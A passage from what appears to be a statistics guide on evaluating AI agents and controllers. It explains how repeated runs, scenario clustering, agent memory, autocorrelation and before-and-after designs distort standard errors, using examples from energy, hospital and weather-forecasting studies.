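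Pooling repeated runs can give a standard error that is wrong both for the tasks tested and for the wider set of tasks they represent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the agent succeeded in about 19.5% of 512 runs, four on each of 128 tasks. Treating all 512 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 points. This is too large for a claim about these 128 tasks alone, because the variation between runs of the same task gives a standard error of 1.0 point. If the tasks are a sample from a wider set, 1.75 points is too small for a claim about that set, because the published figures imply a standard error of about 3 points.

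At the extreme, an evaluator has a single scenario. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents one task, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. When they tested the finished programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. One agent had gained more than the others from a switch to a larger model, by 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors, but that advantage was no longer clear on the later flights. With 52 runs, they could measure the advantage well on one year's data, but not whether it would last.

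### Welch's t-test as a default

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) recommends Welch's t-test as a default for comparing two versions of an agent that searches for security flaws. The test copes with unequal numbers of runs and does not assume that the two groups have equal variances, which is useful because one version may be much more erratic than the other. But it still assumes independent observations, so the result depends on what the analyst enters as an observation.

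Welch's test on the example's 200 pooled runs per agent gives p of about 0.01, which overstates the certainty just as before. Using each agent's four success rates instead is better, and gives t = 2.19 and p of about 0.07, but the test still treats the two agents' scenarios as unrelated when they are the same four. The paired test gives p = 0.21. Pairing makes the comparison less precise here because the new agent did best on refunds, where the old one did worst, and worst on address changes, where the old one did best. Welch's test doesn't account for this pattern, so it understates the uncertainty. Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because two systems tend to do poorly on the same scenarios.

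Welch's test is reasonable when the two versions faced different, independently chosen scenarios. It also suits a comparison of complete passes through a fixed set, with each pass's overall score as one observation, though the conclusion then covers only that set. Conde and colleagues' experiments used three targets and three runs, which is very little for either purpose. For such small studies they advise also reporting Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. In the example, Cohen's d is about 0.26 if the analyst uses single runs and 1.5 if she uses the scenario averages, so a report should state which she used.

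### Mixed-effects and hierarchical models

A paired t-test on scenario averages is hard to extend when scenarios have different numbers of runs, belong to larger groups, or involve many systems. Mixed-effects models handle these cases in one analysis. The analyst models each result as the sum of a fixed effect for the system, a random effect for the scenario, another for how much the system's advantage differs in that scenario, and run-to-run noise. She assumes that the scenario effects come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its variance rather than treating each effect as a separate unknown. For pass-or-fail results, a generalised linear mixed model uses the sum of the fixed and random effects to model the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

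Institute for Defense Analyses researchers use such models for military trials, with test days in place of scenarios. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* presents their example of a radar on an unmanned aircraft that must locate ships to within 250 metres. The test lasts six days spread over a month, and each day's sea and weather affect all of that day's measurements. The model includes distance to the target as a fixed effect and the day as a random effect, so the analysts can estimate performance on future days as well as on those six. The article says that accounting for the correlation between measurements from the same day gives smaller uncertainties. This is true for comparisons within a day, such as near targets against far ones, because the day's conditions cancel out. For the radar's average error on future days, a correct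 model normally gives a wider interval than one that ignores the days.

Mixed models also separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated runs of the same question. In NIST's tests, language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical arguments. Scores on the table questions varied less between runs but more from question to question. Repeating each question would therefore reduce the statistical error less for the tables than for the logic.

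The analysis must include the right random effects. With repeated runs, leaving out the system-by-scenario effect would again compare the systems against the wrong measure of variation and give the p-value of 0.01. Mandujano Reyes's first analysis had a different omission: it included a random effect for each subject but not for each question. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157 instead of 0.0130, because the analysis lost the precision that the shared questions should have provided. In one of his simulations, the software estimated both random variances as zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary analysis without clustering.

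Bayesian hierarchical models have a similar structure but also require a prior, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before the analyst sees the data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework for such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data. They argue that this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where t-tests become unreliable. That is plausible when there are many groups with few observations each, because each group's estimate draws on data from the others, but it doesn't show that a few groups are enough.

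The number of scenarios determines how well anyone can estimate the variance between them. With four scenarios, if improvements are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, or from 8.5 to 56 points in the example. A mixed model with the right terms gives essentially the same answer as the paired t-test (t = 1.59 with 3 degrees of freedom) because it uses the same four scenarios.

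With few scenarios, a Bayesian model relies heavily on its prior to estimate how much results vary between them. Luettgau and colleagues' first example estimates one model's performance in two domains, coding and reasoning, where it answered about 47% and 84% of questions correctly. On the log-odds scale, those two scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3, but the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its probability below about 0.2. A rough calculation combining this prior with the two scores puts the most probable standard deviation at about 0.35. The prior therefore greatly reduces the apparent variation between domains, which would make a prediction for a third domain much too confident. An analyst with results from many earlier evaluations could add real information by choosing a prior that reflects them. Without such evidence, she should try several priors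 and report how much the answer changes.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models perform equally well if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with few scenarios, because a very wide interval can contain almost any other, so a lack of data can be mistaken for equivalence. To show that two agents are equally good, an evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference in their performance that is narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters in practice.

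### Agents that keep memory

All of these methods assume that runs of the same agent on the same scenario are independent attempts by the same system. An agent that keeps memory between runs breaks this assumption. If it records on Monday that a refund needs a manager's code, it already knows this when Tuesday's run starts. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that an agent that retains state is a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has changed its software.

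When an agent learns from one run to the next, each of fifty consecutive runs depends on the ones before it. The average success rate then depends on when the evaluator starts and stops, and the variation between runs reflects both chance and learning. An agent that fails its first 25 runs and succeeds in the next 25 has the same average as one that succeeds at random half the time, but it is much more likely to succeed on the fifty-first run.

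Evaluators can restore the agent's memory and environment to the same starting state before every run, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did by giving each run its own isolated container. These runs are genuine repeats, but they describe only an agent in that starting state. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains a picture of events from one watch officer to the next. They note that freezing its memory would preserve the tested configuration but undermine the ability the military wants. To measure an agent that learns in use, the evaluator should start several copies from the same state, let each work through its own long sequence of tasks, and count each sequence as one observation. Fifty runs by each of six copies would give six independent observations of how the agent develops.

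## Allowing for correlation between neighbouring measurements in time

An AI controller that runs a building's cooling plant produces one long series of hourly energy readings, with no people or sites to treat as clusters. Neighbouring readings are still similar, because most things that affect energy use last longer than an hour. A hot spell lasts for days, and a slowly clogging filter wastes energy until someone replaces it. Similarly, a queue in an emergency department carries over from one hour to the next, and a ward that is short of nurses on Tuesday is often short of them on Wednesday. Statisticians call the correlation between a series and its own earlier values autocorrelation.

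In an invented example, a building's operator runs the old controller for 30 days and a new AI controller for the next 30, which gives 720 hourly readings for each. The plant averages 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour with the old controller and 192 with the new one, with a standard deviation of 40 in both periods. An ordinary t-test gives a standard error of 40 × √(2/720) = 2.1 kWh, so t is 3.8 and p is about 0.0002.

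### The first-order autoregressive model

The simplest model of autocorrelation assumes that each reading keeps a fixed fraction of the previous reading's deviation from the average and adds something new. If eₜ is the deviation in hour t, then

eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + wₜ

where wₜ is a random shock, independent of all earlier ones, and φ (phi) is a coefficient between −1 and 1. This is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). If φ is 0.9 and the plant uses 10 kWh more than average in one hour, it will use about 9 more in the next hour and 8.1 more in the hour after that. The correlation between readings k hours apart is φᵏ.

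The earlier formula for the variance of a mean adds up all the variances and covariances and divides by n². Here there are n variances of s². There are also 2(n − k) covariances between readings k hours apart, because each of the n − k pairs counts once in each order, and each covariance is φᵏs². So

variance of the mean = (s²/n) × [1 + 2 × (sum over k of (1 − k/n)φᵏ)]

In a long series, φᵏ has shrunk to almost nothing before k/n becomes noticeable. The sum is then close to φ + φ² + φ³ + …, which equals φ/(1 − φ), and the bracket becomes 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ), or (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). This factor does the same job as the design effect for clusters. Dividing n by it gives

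effective sample size = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With φ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so 720 hourly readings give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The standard error in the example rises from 2.1 to 9.2 kWh, t falls to 0.87 and p rises to about 0.39. The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of 10 kWh per hour to a saving of 26 kWh per hour.

The next table shows what happens when an analyst ignores the problem and runs an ordinary t-test on two separate stretches of time, with no true difference between them:

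| φ | Variance multiplied by | Effective size of 720 readings | True false-positive rate of a 5% t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 589 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 388 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 240 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 5.67 | 127 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 38 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 18 | 75% |

At φ = 0.9 the true standard error is √19, or 4.36, times the ordinary one. The t-test is therefore significant whenever the difference exceeds 1.96/4.36 = 0.45 true standard errors, which happens 65% of the time by chance alone.

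Running each controller for a year instead of a month would make the estimate of the saving more precise, but the t-test's false-positive rate would stay at 65%, because the ordinary standard error would shrink by the same factor as the true one. If the meter reported every 15 minutes, each period would have 2,880 readings, but φ between neighbouring readings would be about 0.974, so the effective sample size would still be 38 and the false-positive rate would rise to about 82%.

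These rates apply when each condition runs in its own stretch of time. If the operator instead switches between the controllers every few hours or days, the correlation becomes an advantage, because neighbouring periods make good comparisons for each other.

Real series are rarely as simple as an AR(1). Energy use follows a daily cycle, so readings 24 hours apart may be more alike than readings 12 hours apart. Analysts therefore usually remove the variation they can explain, such as the typical pattern for each hour of the week and the effect of outdoor temperature, and then estimate φ from the residuals. This can also make estimates much more precise. If modelling the weather reduced φ from 0.9 to 0.5, the 720 readings would be worth 240 independent readings instead of 38.

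### Plots and tests for autocorrelation

An autocorrelation plot has one bar for each lag, and the bar's height is the correlation between residuals that many steps apart. The analyst should measure residuals from each period's average, because a real difference between the periods would otherwise look like autocorrelation. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.9, the bars shrink gradually, from 0.9 at lag 1 to 0.81 at lag 2 and 0.73 at lag 3. Software usually draws a band at about ±2/√n, and most of the bars would fall inside it if the readings were independent.

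The Durbin-Watson statistic measures the correlation between neighbouring residuals, called the lag-1 correlation. It is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals, which is roughly 2 × (1 − the lag-1 correlation). A value near 2 indicates little or no lag-1 correlation, and values closer to 0 indicate stronger positive correlation.

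Yun, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of New Bed Assignment Information System*, checked for correlation between weeks in data from a hospital in southern Taiwan that had replaced telephone calls with software for assigning beds. They matched emergency visits from 2016, before the change, with similar visits from 2018, after it, and grouped the 89,818 matched visits into 105 weekly figures for length of stay, 53 from 2016 and 52 from 2018. The Durbin-Watson statistic was 1.20, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between neighbouring weeks. A partial autocorrelation plot, which shows the correlation at each lag that shorter lags don't explain, suggested that an AR(1) model was adequate.

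With 105 points the checks worked, but many evaluations have only 20 or 30. The band on an autocorrelation plot of 24 points is about ±0.4, so a φ of 0.3, enough to triple the false-positive rate, would usually stay inside it. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the Durbin-Watson test detects autocorrelation. The study simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of settings, using series of 6 to 100 points with a change halfway through and AR(1) errors. With 48 points and φ = 0.2, the test detected the autocorrelation 7% of the time, wrongly found none 63% of the time, and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points it detected a φ of 0.8 only 26% of the time, and with fewer than 12 points it never detected any.

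Part of the reason is that a correlation calculated from few points is very noisy and biased downwards. If energy use drifts upwards for most of a short series, the fitted average or trend line follows the drift, so the residuals look less correlated than the true deviations are. Turner and colleagues recommend the test only for series of more than 100 points, and advise against using it to decide whether to correct for autocorrelation. An evaluator with hourly, daily or weekly data should assume that autocorrelation is present and choose a correction.

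### Averages over longer periods

The easiest correction is to average the readings over longer periods and run the t-test on the averages, just as an evaluator can average each employee's tickets. The periods must be long enough for neighbouring averages to be almost uncorrelated, but short enough to leave a reasonable number of averages.

Daily averages would not quite be enough for the cooling plant. If φ is 0.9 from hour to hour, the correlation between one day's average and the next is about 0.26, and a t-test on 30 daily averages per controller has a false-positive rate of about 12%. Weekly averages have a correlation of 0.03, which brings the rate close to 5%. But a 30-day period contains only four full weeks, and with four averages per controller the threshold for t is 2.45 instead of 1.96. Averages over whole days or weeks also remove the daily or weekly cycle.

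The operator could check the averaging period on old records by taking a year in which nothing changed, cutting it into pairs of adjacent 30-day periods, and counting how often the planned test finds a difference within a pair. If it finds one in much more than 5% of pairs, the averaging period is too short or something else, such as the change of season, is making the periods differ. A single year provides only a handful of pairs, so this works best with several years of data or several buildings.

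### Newey-West standard errors

Analysts who want to keep every reading can use Newey-West standard errors. These leave the estimate of the effect alone and change only its uncertainty, much as cluster-robust standard errors do. For the mean of one series, the analyst calculates c₀, the variance of the residuals, and then c₁, c₂ and so on, the covariances between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on, up to a chosen maximum lag L. Then

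variance of the mean = (1/n) × [c₀ + 2 × (sum over j from 1 to L of (1 − j/(L + 1))cⱼ)]

The weights decline because covariances at long lags are hard to estimate, and they also guarantee that the variance is never negative.

If L is too small, the estimate leaves out most of the correlation. With L = 1 and an AR(1) series, the bracket is c₀(1 + φ) instead of c₀(1 + φ)/(1 − φ), so the standard error is √(1 − φ) times its correct value. With φ = 0.9, the standard error is about a third of its correct value, and the t-test's false-positive rate falls only from 65% to about 54%. Lowering the rate to about 11% takes 24 lags, and lowering it to 7% takes 72. These figures assume that the analyst knows every covariance exactly.

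Yun and colleagues used Newey-West errors and chose the lag from their autocorrelation plots, which suggested an order of 1. They estimated that the typical stay of patients admitted to the hospital fell by 2.82 hours (p = 0.023). The Durbin-Watson statistic for these patients was 1.35, which implies a φ of about 0.33. If the correction used one lag, the standard error was probably about 18% too small, and a better estimate would give a p-value of about 0.06. The result for all patients, a fall of 0.75 hours with p below 0.001, would still be significant.

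### Autoregressive error models

An analyst can also build the autocorrelation into the model and estimate φ together with the effect, instead of correcting the standard error afterwards. The Prais-Winsten method fits an ordinary regression, estimates φ from its residuals, and subtracts φ times the previous value from every value in the data. If the estimate is right, only the independent shocks remain in the errors, and an ordinary regression on the transformed data gives correct standard errors. The software repeats these steps until the estimate of φ settles.

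The analyst has to choose how many earlier values the model includes and how to estimate the coefficients. A popular method, which software often labels ARIMA, estimates everything at once by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) also accounts for the variation absorbed by the fitted averages and trends, which reduces the downward bias in the estimate of φ.

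Small errors in φ matter most when φ is high. If the true value is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.8, the variance is multiplied by 9 instead of 19. The standard error is then 31% too small, and the false-positive rate is about 18%.

### The moving block bootstrap

The bootstraps in earlier sections kept related records together by resampling whole customers or changing the residuals of whole clusters. The moving block bootstrap similarly keeps neighbouring measurements together. The analyst draws blocks at random, with replacement, from all possible runs of, say, 48 consecutive hours, and joins them end to end until the series is as long as the original. She recalculates the estimate on many such series and uses the standard deviation of those estimates as the standard error.

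Resampling blocks preserves the autocorrelation except at the joins, whereas resampling single hours would destroy it. Choosing the block length involves the same compromise as choosing the length of an averaging period. For the mean of the cooling plant's series, 24-hour blocks would give a standard error about 20% too small, and week-long blocks would give one only 3% too small on average. But 30 days contain only about four separate weeks, so the estimate from week-long blocks would be erratic.

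Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, used this method to compare controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a 141,000-square-foot building at Berkeley. The controllers ran in different weather, so comparing plain averages would have been unfair. For each controller, they fitted a smooth curve of hourly energy use against outdoor temperature. They then tested whether the curves and average daily energy use differed between controllers. A t-test cannot compare two curves, and a standard bootstrap of the residuals assumes that the residuals are independent.

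The study compared two alternatives with the manufacturer's default controller. One followed a schedule of temperature settings, and the other learned a model of the building and used it to plan ahead. The curves for both alternatives differed from the default's (p = 0.002). The learning controller used an average of 1.53 megawatt-hours less per day (p = 0.002). The scheduled controller used 1.16 megawatt-hours less (p = 0.08), so its saving could plausibly be due to chance, even though the shape of its curve had changed. A t-test on hourly data would probably have made both savings look nearly certain.

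The block bootstrap allowed for the remaining autocorrelation, and the curves adjusted for outdoor temperature, but the comparison did not adjust for how many people were in the building. If one controller ran during a quieter period, some of its measured saving would be due to lower occupancy.

### Corrections in short series

All of these corrections rely on estimating how strongly neighbouring values are related, which is hard to do from few points. Turner and colleagues compared regression-based methods in simulations. Every method gave unbiased estimates of the effect but underestimated the autocorrelation, so the 95% confidence intervals usually contained the true effect less than 95% of the time.

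Uncorrected ordinary regression performed worse as autocorrelated series got longer. Newey-West errors with one lag were only slightly better, and their intervals contained the truth less than 90% of the time except in the longest series with weak autocorrelation. REML did best overall. With the Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the standard error, its intervals contained the truth 95% of the time in autocorrelated series of more than 30 points, though they were sometimes too wide and missed real effects. Below about 12 points, the corrections made the results worse because they estimated autocorrelation so poorly, and ordinary regression was the least bad option. The simulations led to a recommendation of at least 24 points.

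Turner and colleagues also re-analysed a real study of whether cleaning hospital rooms with bleach reduced *C. difficile* infections, using 10 monthly figures from before the change and 24 from after it. The Durbin-Watson statistic was 1.86, which suggested no autocorrelation, but the REML estimate of φ was 0.23. The p-value for the immediate drop in infections was 0.002 with Newey-West errors, 0.008 with ordinary regression and 0.095 with REML and the Satterthwaite adjustment. An evaluator who tried all of these methods and reported the smallest p-value would be choosing Newey-West, which was among the least reliable methods in the simulations.

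*Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) applied six methods to 190 published series, mostly from public health, with a median of 41 points. Two methods disagreed about whether a result was significant in 4% to 25% of the series, depending on the pair. For the immediate change, Newey-West errors gave a significant result and adjusted REML did not in 20% of the series, while the reverse happened in 1%. Turner and colleagues recommend choosing the method before seeing the data.

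Their estimates of φ also show that autocorrelation is easy to miss in short series. Across all the series, the median was 0.20 with REML but only about 0.05 with the other two methods that estimate it. In the series with at least 100 points, all three medians were about 0.2, so the near-zero values in the shorter series probably come from the methods and not the data. An uncorrected t-test on a long series has a false-positive rate of 11% at φ = 0.2, so an analyst who finds no autocorrelation in 30 weekly figures should still expect to report too many effects if they use an uncorrected test.

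### The re-analysis of published before-and-after studies

Ramsay, Matowe and colleagues (2003), in *Interrupted Time Series Designs in Health Technology Assessment*, checked how often such mistakes changed published conclusions. They collected 58 studies with repeated measurements before and after a change, 20 on mass-media health campaigns and 38 on clinical guidelines. The typical study had about ten measurements before the change. The original researchers had analysed 37 of the 58 inappropriately, mostly by using a t-test to compare the measurements before the change with those after it.

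Ramsay and colleagues could recover the data for 33 of these 37 studies from the published tables and graphs. They re-analysed the data with regressions that allowed for trends and, where appropriate, for autocorrelation. All 33 studies had originally reported that the change was effective. The re-analysis found no significant change in 7 of the 15 media studies and 8 of the 18 guideline studies, or 15 of 33 in total.

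Autocorrelation was probably not the main reason. The average estimate of φ was −0.18 in the media studies and 0.06 in the guideline studies, and eight of the 33 series already had a significant trend before the change, which a t-test cannot separate from an effect. But estimates of φ from series this short tend to be too low, so the true autocorrelation may have been larger. Ramsay and colleagues also point out that many of the studies were too small to detect a moderate effect, so some of the 15 changes may have worked. Even so, the re-analysis shows that nearly half of these claims lacked the reported statistical support.

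### Tests of weather forecasts

Unpredictable weather can last for a week, and forecasts made during it tend to be poor. To compare two models, weather researchers therefore run both from the same starting times, subtract one model's error from the other's for each start, and analyse the series of differences. The subtraction cancels much of the effect of a bad week, so the comparison itself corrects for much of the correlation. The operator of the cooling plant cannot do this, because only one controller can run the building at a time.

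Some autocorrelation remains in the differences, so forecasters also correct the standard error. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced a machine-learned forecasting model, compared it with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on two forecasts a day throughout 2018. It used a paired t-test with a correction, taken from ECMWF research, that assumes each difference depends on the previous two. The correction multiplied the standard error by between 1.21 and 6.75, depending on the weather variable and how far ahead the forecast was made. The 730 forecasts were therefore equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, and the largest corrections were generally for short-range forecasts.

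*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) applied the same kind of test to 244 forecasts from four months in different seasons. Because of correlation, these were equivalent to between 90 and 215 independent forecasts. In July, GraphCast's average error in atmospheric pressure patterns was 26 m²/s² larger than the physics-based model's (about 2.7 metres in the height of a pressure surface), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). For forecasts 12 hours ahead, pooled over all four months, GraphCast's error was smaller by only 3.7 m²/s², but that difference was significant (p = 0.0004).

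Other papers correct for autocorrelation in different ways. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), on models that forecast weeks or months ahead, uses the formula n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), with φ set to the lag-1 correlation of the differences. It caps the result at n, so an estimate of φ that is negative by chance cannot reduce the estimated uncertainty. *GenCast* (2023) uses a block bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and an algorithm that chooses the block length from the data. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) uses a permutation test, which compares the real difference between two models with the differences produced by shuffling the models' forecasts. It shuffles whole blocks of time, 1,000 times, to preserve the autocorrelation.

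ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from a machine-learned weather model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's medium-range errors are 5–15% lower than the physics-based system's for most variables. Before replacing a version, ECMWF runs the old and new versions from the same starting times and publishes a grid of results that marks which differences are significant at the 95% level. ECMWF put the second version of AIFS into service on 12 May 2026. Its *Scorecard* for the upgrade of the single-forecast model covers forecasts one to ten days ahead, started twice a day from January to March 2026, for a total of 180 starts.

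That is a small sample for detecting modest improvements. If the differences were as autocorrelated as GraphCast's, 180 forecasts would provide as much information as between 4 and 124 independent ones, and they cover only one season. Earlier comparisons were longer. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* compared the first version of the ensemble model with its physics-based counterpart, using forecasts from about 730 start times over a full year. An ensemble model produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather. The 2026 scorecard also contains roughly 2,000 combinations of region, variable and lead time for each measure of error, so about 100 would be marked significant by chance even if the two versions were equally good and the test were exact.

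A system with a lower average error can still be worse at some locations. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's AI system, AIFS, with its physics-based system at individual weather stations, using a Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether two series of forecast errors differ on average. After both systems' wind forecasts were statistically corrected, the difference one day ahead was significant at 25% of stations, and the physics-based system was better at 71% of those. In the tropics, the corrected AIFS forecasts were better at every lead time.

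## Comparing before and after deployment

A before-and-after difference includes both the system's effect and the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods, even when its margin of error is correct.

### Trends, seasons and other changes

Suppose the support desk gives everyone the assistant at once, leaving no control group. Its staff are gaining experience, and for years their average time per ticket has fallen by 0.1 minutes a month. If the manager compares the twelve months before the launch with the twelve months after it, the second average will be 1.2 minutes lower even if the assistant has no effect. This bias is the monthly trend multiplied by the number of months between the midpoints of the two periods. Longer periods make the averages more precise but also increase the bias.

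*Segmented Linear Regression Models for Assessing Change in Retrospective Studies in Healthcare* (Valsamis, Ricketts and colleagues, 2019) simulates an outcome that follows a trend and is unaffected by a hypothetical intervention. An ordinary before-and-after comparison still gives p = 0.0002 because of the trend. Using only the data closest to the intervention reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, and it discards most of the data.

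A manager who compares December through April with the previous July through November may mistake a seasonal difference for an effect of the deployment. Comparing the same months in two successive years removes the seasonal pattern, but the midpoints are then a year apart, so the difference again includes 1.2 minutes of trend at the support desk.

Organisations often make other changes when they deploy an AI system, such as retraining staff or rewriting procedures, and a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect. The launch can also change how the organisation records the outcome. If an AI assistant automatically closes a ticket when a customer stops replying, the average closing time will fall even though nobody gets help sooner.

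### Regression to the mean

Organisations often try a new system first where results are worst. Suppose the owner of many buildings scores each one's yearly energy use on an index with an average of 100, and installs an AI controller in the buildings that scored 130. The correlation between a building's scores in successive years is 0.6. If the average and the spread of the scores stay the same, the expected score next year with no effect at all is

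100 + 0.6 × (130 − 100) = 118

A building scores 130 partly for lasting reasons, such as poor insulation, and partly for temporary ones, such as a faulty valve that someone later repairs. A correlation of 0.6 means that lasting differences account for 60% of the variance in scores. On average, 18 of the 30 excess points are lasting and the other 12 disappear. The owner credits the controller with the resulting 9% fall in energy use.

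A significance test doesn't protect against this. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15, next year's scores for these buildings will have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 12 around 118. With 25 buildings, the average fall of 12 points has a standard error of 2.4, so t is 5.

Using a baseline year that played no part in choosing the buildings reduces this bias. The owner could choose the buildings using their 2024 scores, use 2025 as the baseline and install the controller in 2026. If the correlation between any two years is 0.6, the expected score is 118 in both 2025 and 2026, and the bias disappears. If the correlation is 0.6 between consecutive years but 0.36 over two years, the expected score still falls from 118 to about 111. Choosing buildings by their average over several years also helps, because temporary problems partly cancel in the average. With a correlation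 of 0.6 between any two years, a building that averaged 130 over four years has an expected score of about 126 in the fifth.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses many measurements, usually weekly or monthly, to model the trend that existed before the change. The standard method is segmented regression:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Sₜ + eₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in month t of the record. Dₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. Sₜ is the number of months since the launch, and is 0 until then. The error, eₜ, should allow for autocorrelation. The coefficients have these meanings:

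- β₀ is the level at the start of the record.
- β₁ is the existing trend, or the change per month before the launch.
- β₂ is the immediate change in level at the launch.
- β₃ is the change in the trend, so the outcome moves by β₁ + β₃ per month after the launch.

Without the system, the model predicts β₀ + β₁t. The estimated effect in any month after the launch is therefore β₂ + β₃Sₜ.

*Effects of increasing compliance with minimal sedation on duration of mechanical ventilation* (Amaral, Kure and Jeffs, 2012) applied this model to a Toronto intensive care unit that had simplified its protocol for reducing sedation. The data were monthly averages of the logarithm of patients' time on a ventilator, for the 12 months before the change and the 12 months after it. Before the change, the time was growing by about 1% a month (a trend of 0.010). It fell immediately by about 12% when the protocol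 changed (−0.129). The trend itself changed by 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

Over a year, the existing trend would have raised the average by about 0.12, almost cancelling the fall, so a plain comparison of the two years on this scale would have shown practically no change. The estimated benefit therefore depends on whether the rise, measured from 12 monthly points, would have continued for another year. The mix of patients also changed, with respiratory cases falling from 28% to 23% of the total. When Amaral and colleagues excluded those cases, the effect disappeared.

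Modelling the trend also reduces precision. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the immediate change is about twice that of a plain difference between two averages, so the evaluator needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

Segmented regression normally allows a break in the line only at the launch, so it can attribute to the system a change that began earlier. Valsamis and colleagues instead fitted models ranging from a single flat line to two joined sloping lines, and estimated from the data where the lines joined. They then tested whether separate models for the periods before and after the intervention fitted better than one model for the whole record.

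They used this method on the records of 2,777 patients with hip fractures at a hospital trust in southern England, which opened a dedicated unit in July 2015. Deaths within 30 days fell from 5.47% to 3.13% (p = 0.014), but they attributed the fall to a decline that ran through the whole period. Waiting times for surgery had fallen mainly in 2011 and 2012, long before the unit opened. By contrast, the median length of stay barely changed, from 15 days to 14 (p = 0.41), but its decline became much faster about six months after the opening, and separate models fitted better than a single one (p = 0.017).

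The conclusion about deaths is weaker than it looks. The best separate models were two flat lines, one for each period. Together they have two parameters, the same number as a single sloping line. An F-test tests whether extra parameters improve the fit enough to justify including them, so it can't show which of these models is better. Deaths may have declined gradually or dropped when the unit opened. The time-series analysis therefore doesn't rule out that the unit saved lives, although the plain before-and-after comparison doesn't establish it.

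### A learning controller in one house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a reinforcement-learning controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller, which learns from the results of its earlier decisions, chose a new thermostat setting for the house's electric heat pump every hour. The researchers compared 23 days with the controller in January and February 2025 with 65 baseline days between December 2022 and April 2023, when the thermostat followed the occupants' settings.

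The two winters had different weather, so the analysis assumed that daily energy use is proportional to how far the outdoor temperature falls below 9.8 °C. The house used 5.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per degree in the baseline period and 4.14 with the controller. The estimated saving was 20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.4%. A second analysis used the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature instead, which gave 5.09 and 4.68 kWh per degree and a saving of 8.0%, with an interval from 4.1% to 11.9%.

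The two figures differ because the house was colder with the controller, at an average of 18.3 °C compared with 19.9 °C. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month. The second model can separate the two sources of the saving. For a day when it is 0 °C outside, it predicts:

| Control | Average indoor temperature | Energy used (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | 19.9 °C | 51.6 |
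| Ordinary thermostat, turned down | 18.3 °C | 43.5 |
| Learning controller | 18.3 °C | 40.0 |

Turning down the ordinary thermostat would have saved 8.1 kWh, and the controller saved another 3.5 kWh. The 20.9% is what the household would save on heating in the same weather, including the saving from keeping the house colder. The 8.0% is the saving from running the equipment more efficiently at a given indoor temperature. A company that advertises the larger figure as the benefit of AI is mostly crediting the AI with the effect of a lower thermostat setting.

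Mulayim and colleagues did not correct either interval for serial correlation. They calculated both using standard linear regression, which assumes independent errors, and then simulated 10 million draws to convert the slopes into percentages. Using that many draws reduces simulation error but adds no information about the house.

The interval around 20.9% would include zero if the true standard error were only 14% larger than the calculated one. For a plain average, a correlation of 0.15 between one day's error and the next would increase the standard error by at least that much, though a slope is usually affected somewhat less. The interval around 8.0% could still exclude zero after a much larger correction. But it is less than a quarter as wide as the other interval, which is surprising because both sets of lines fit the data about equally well.

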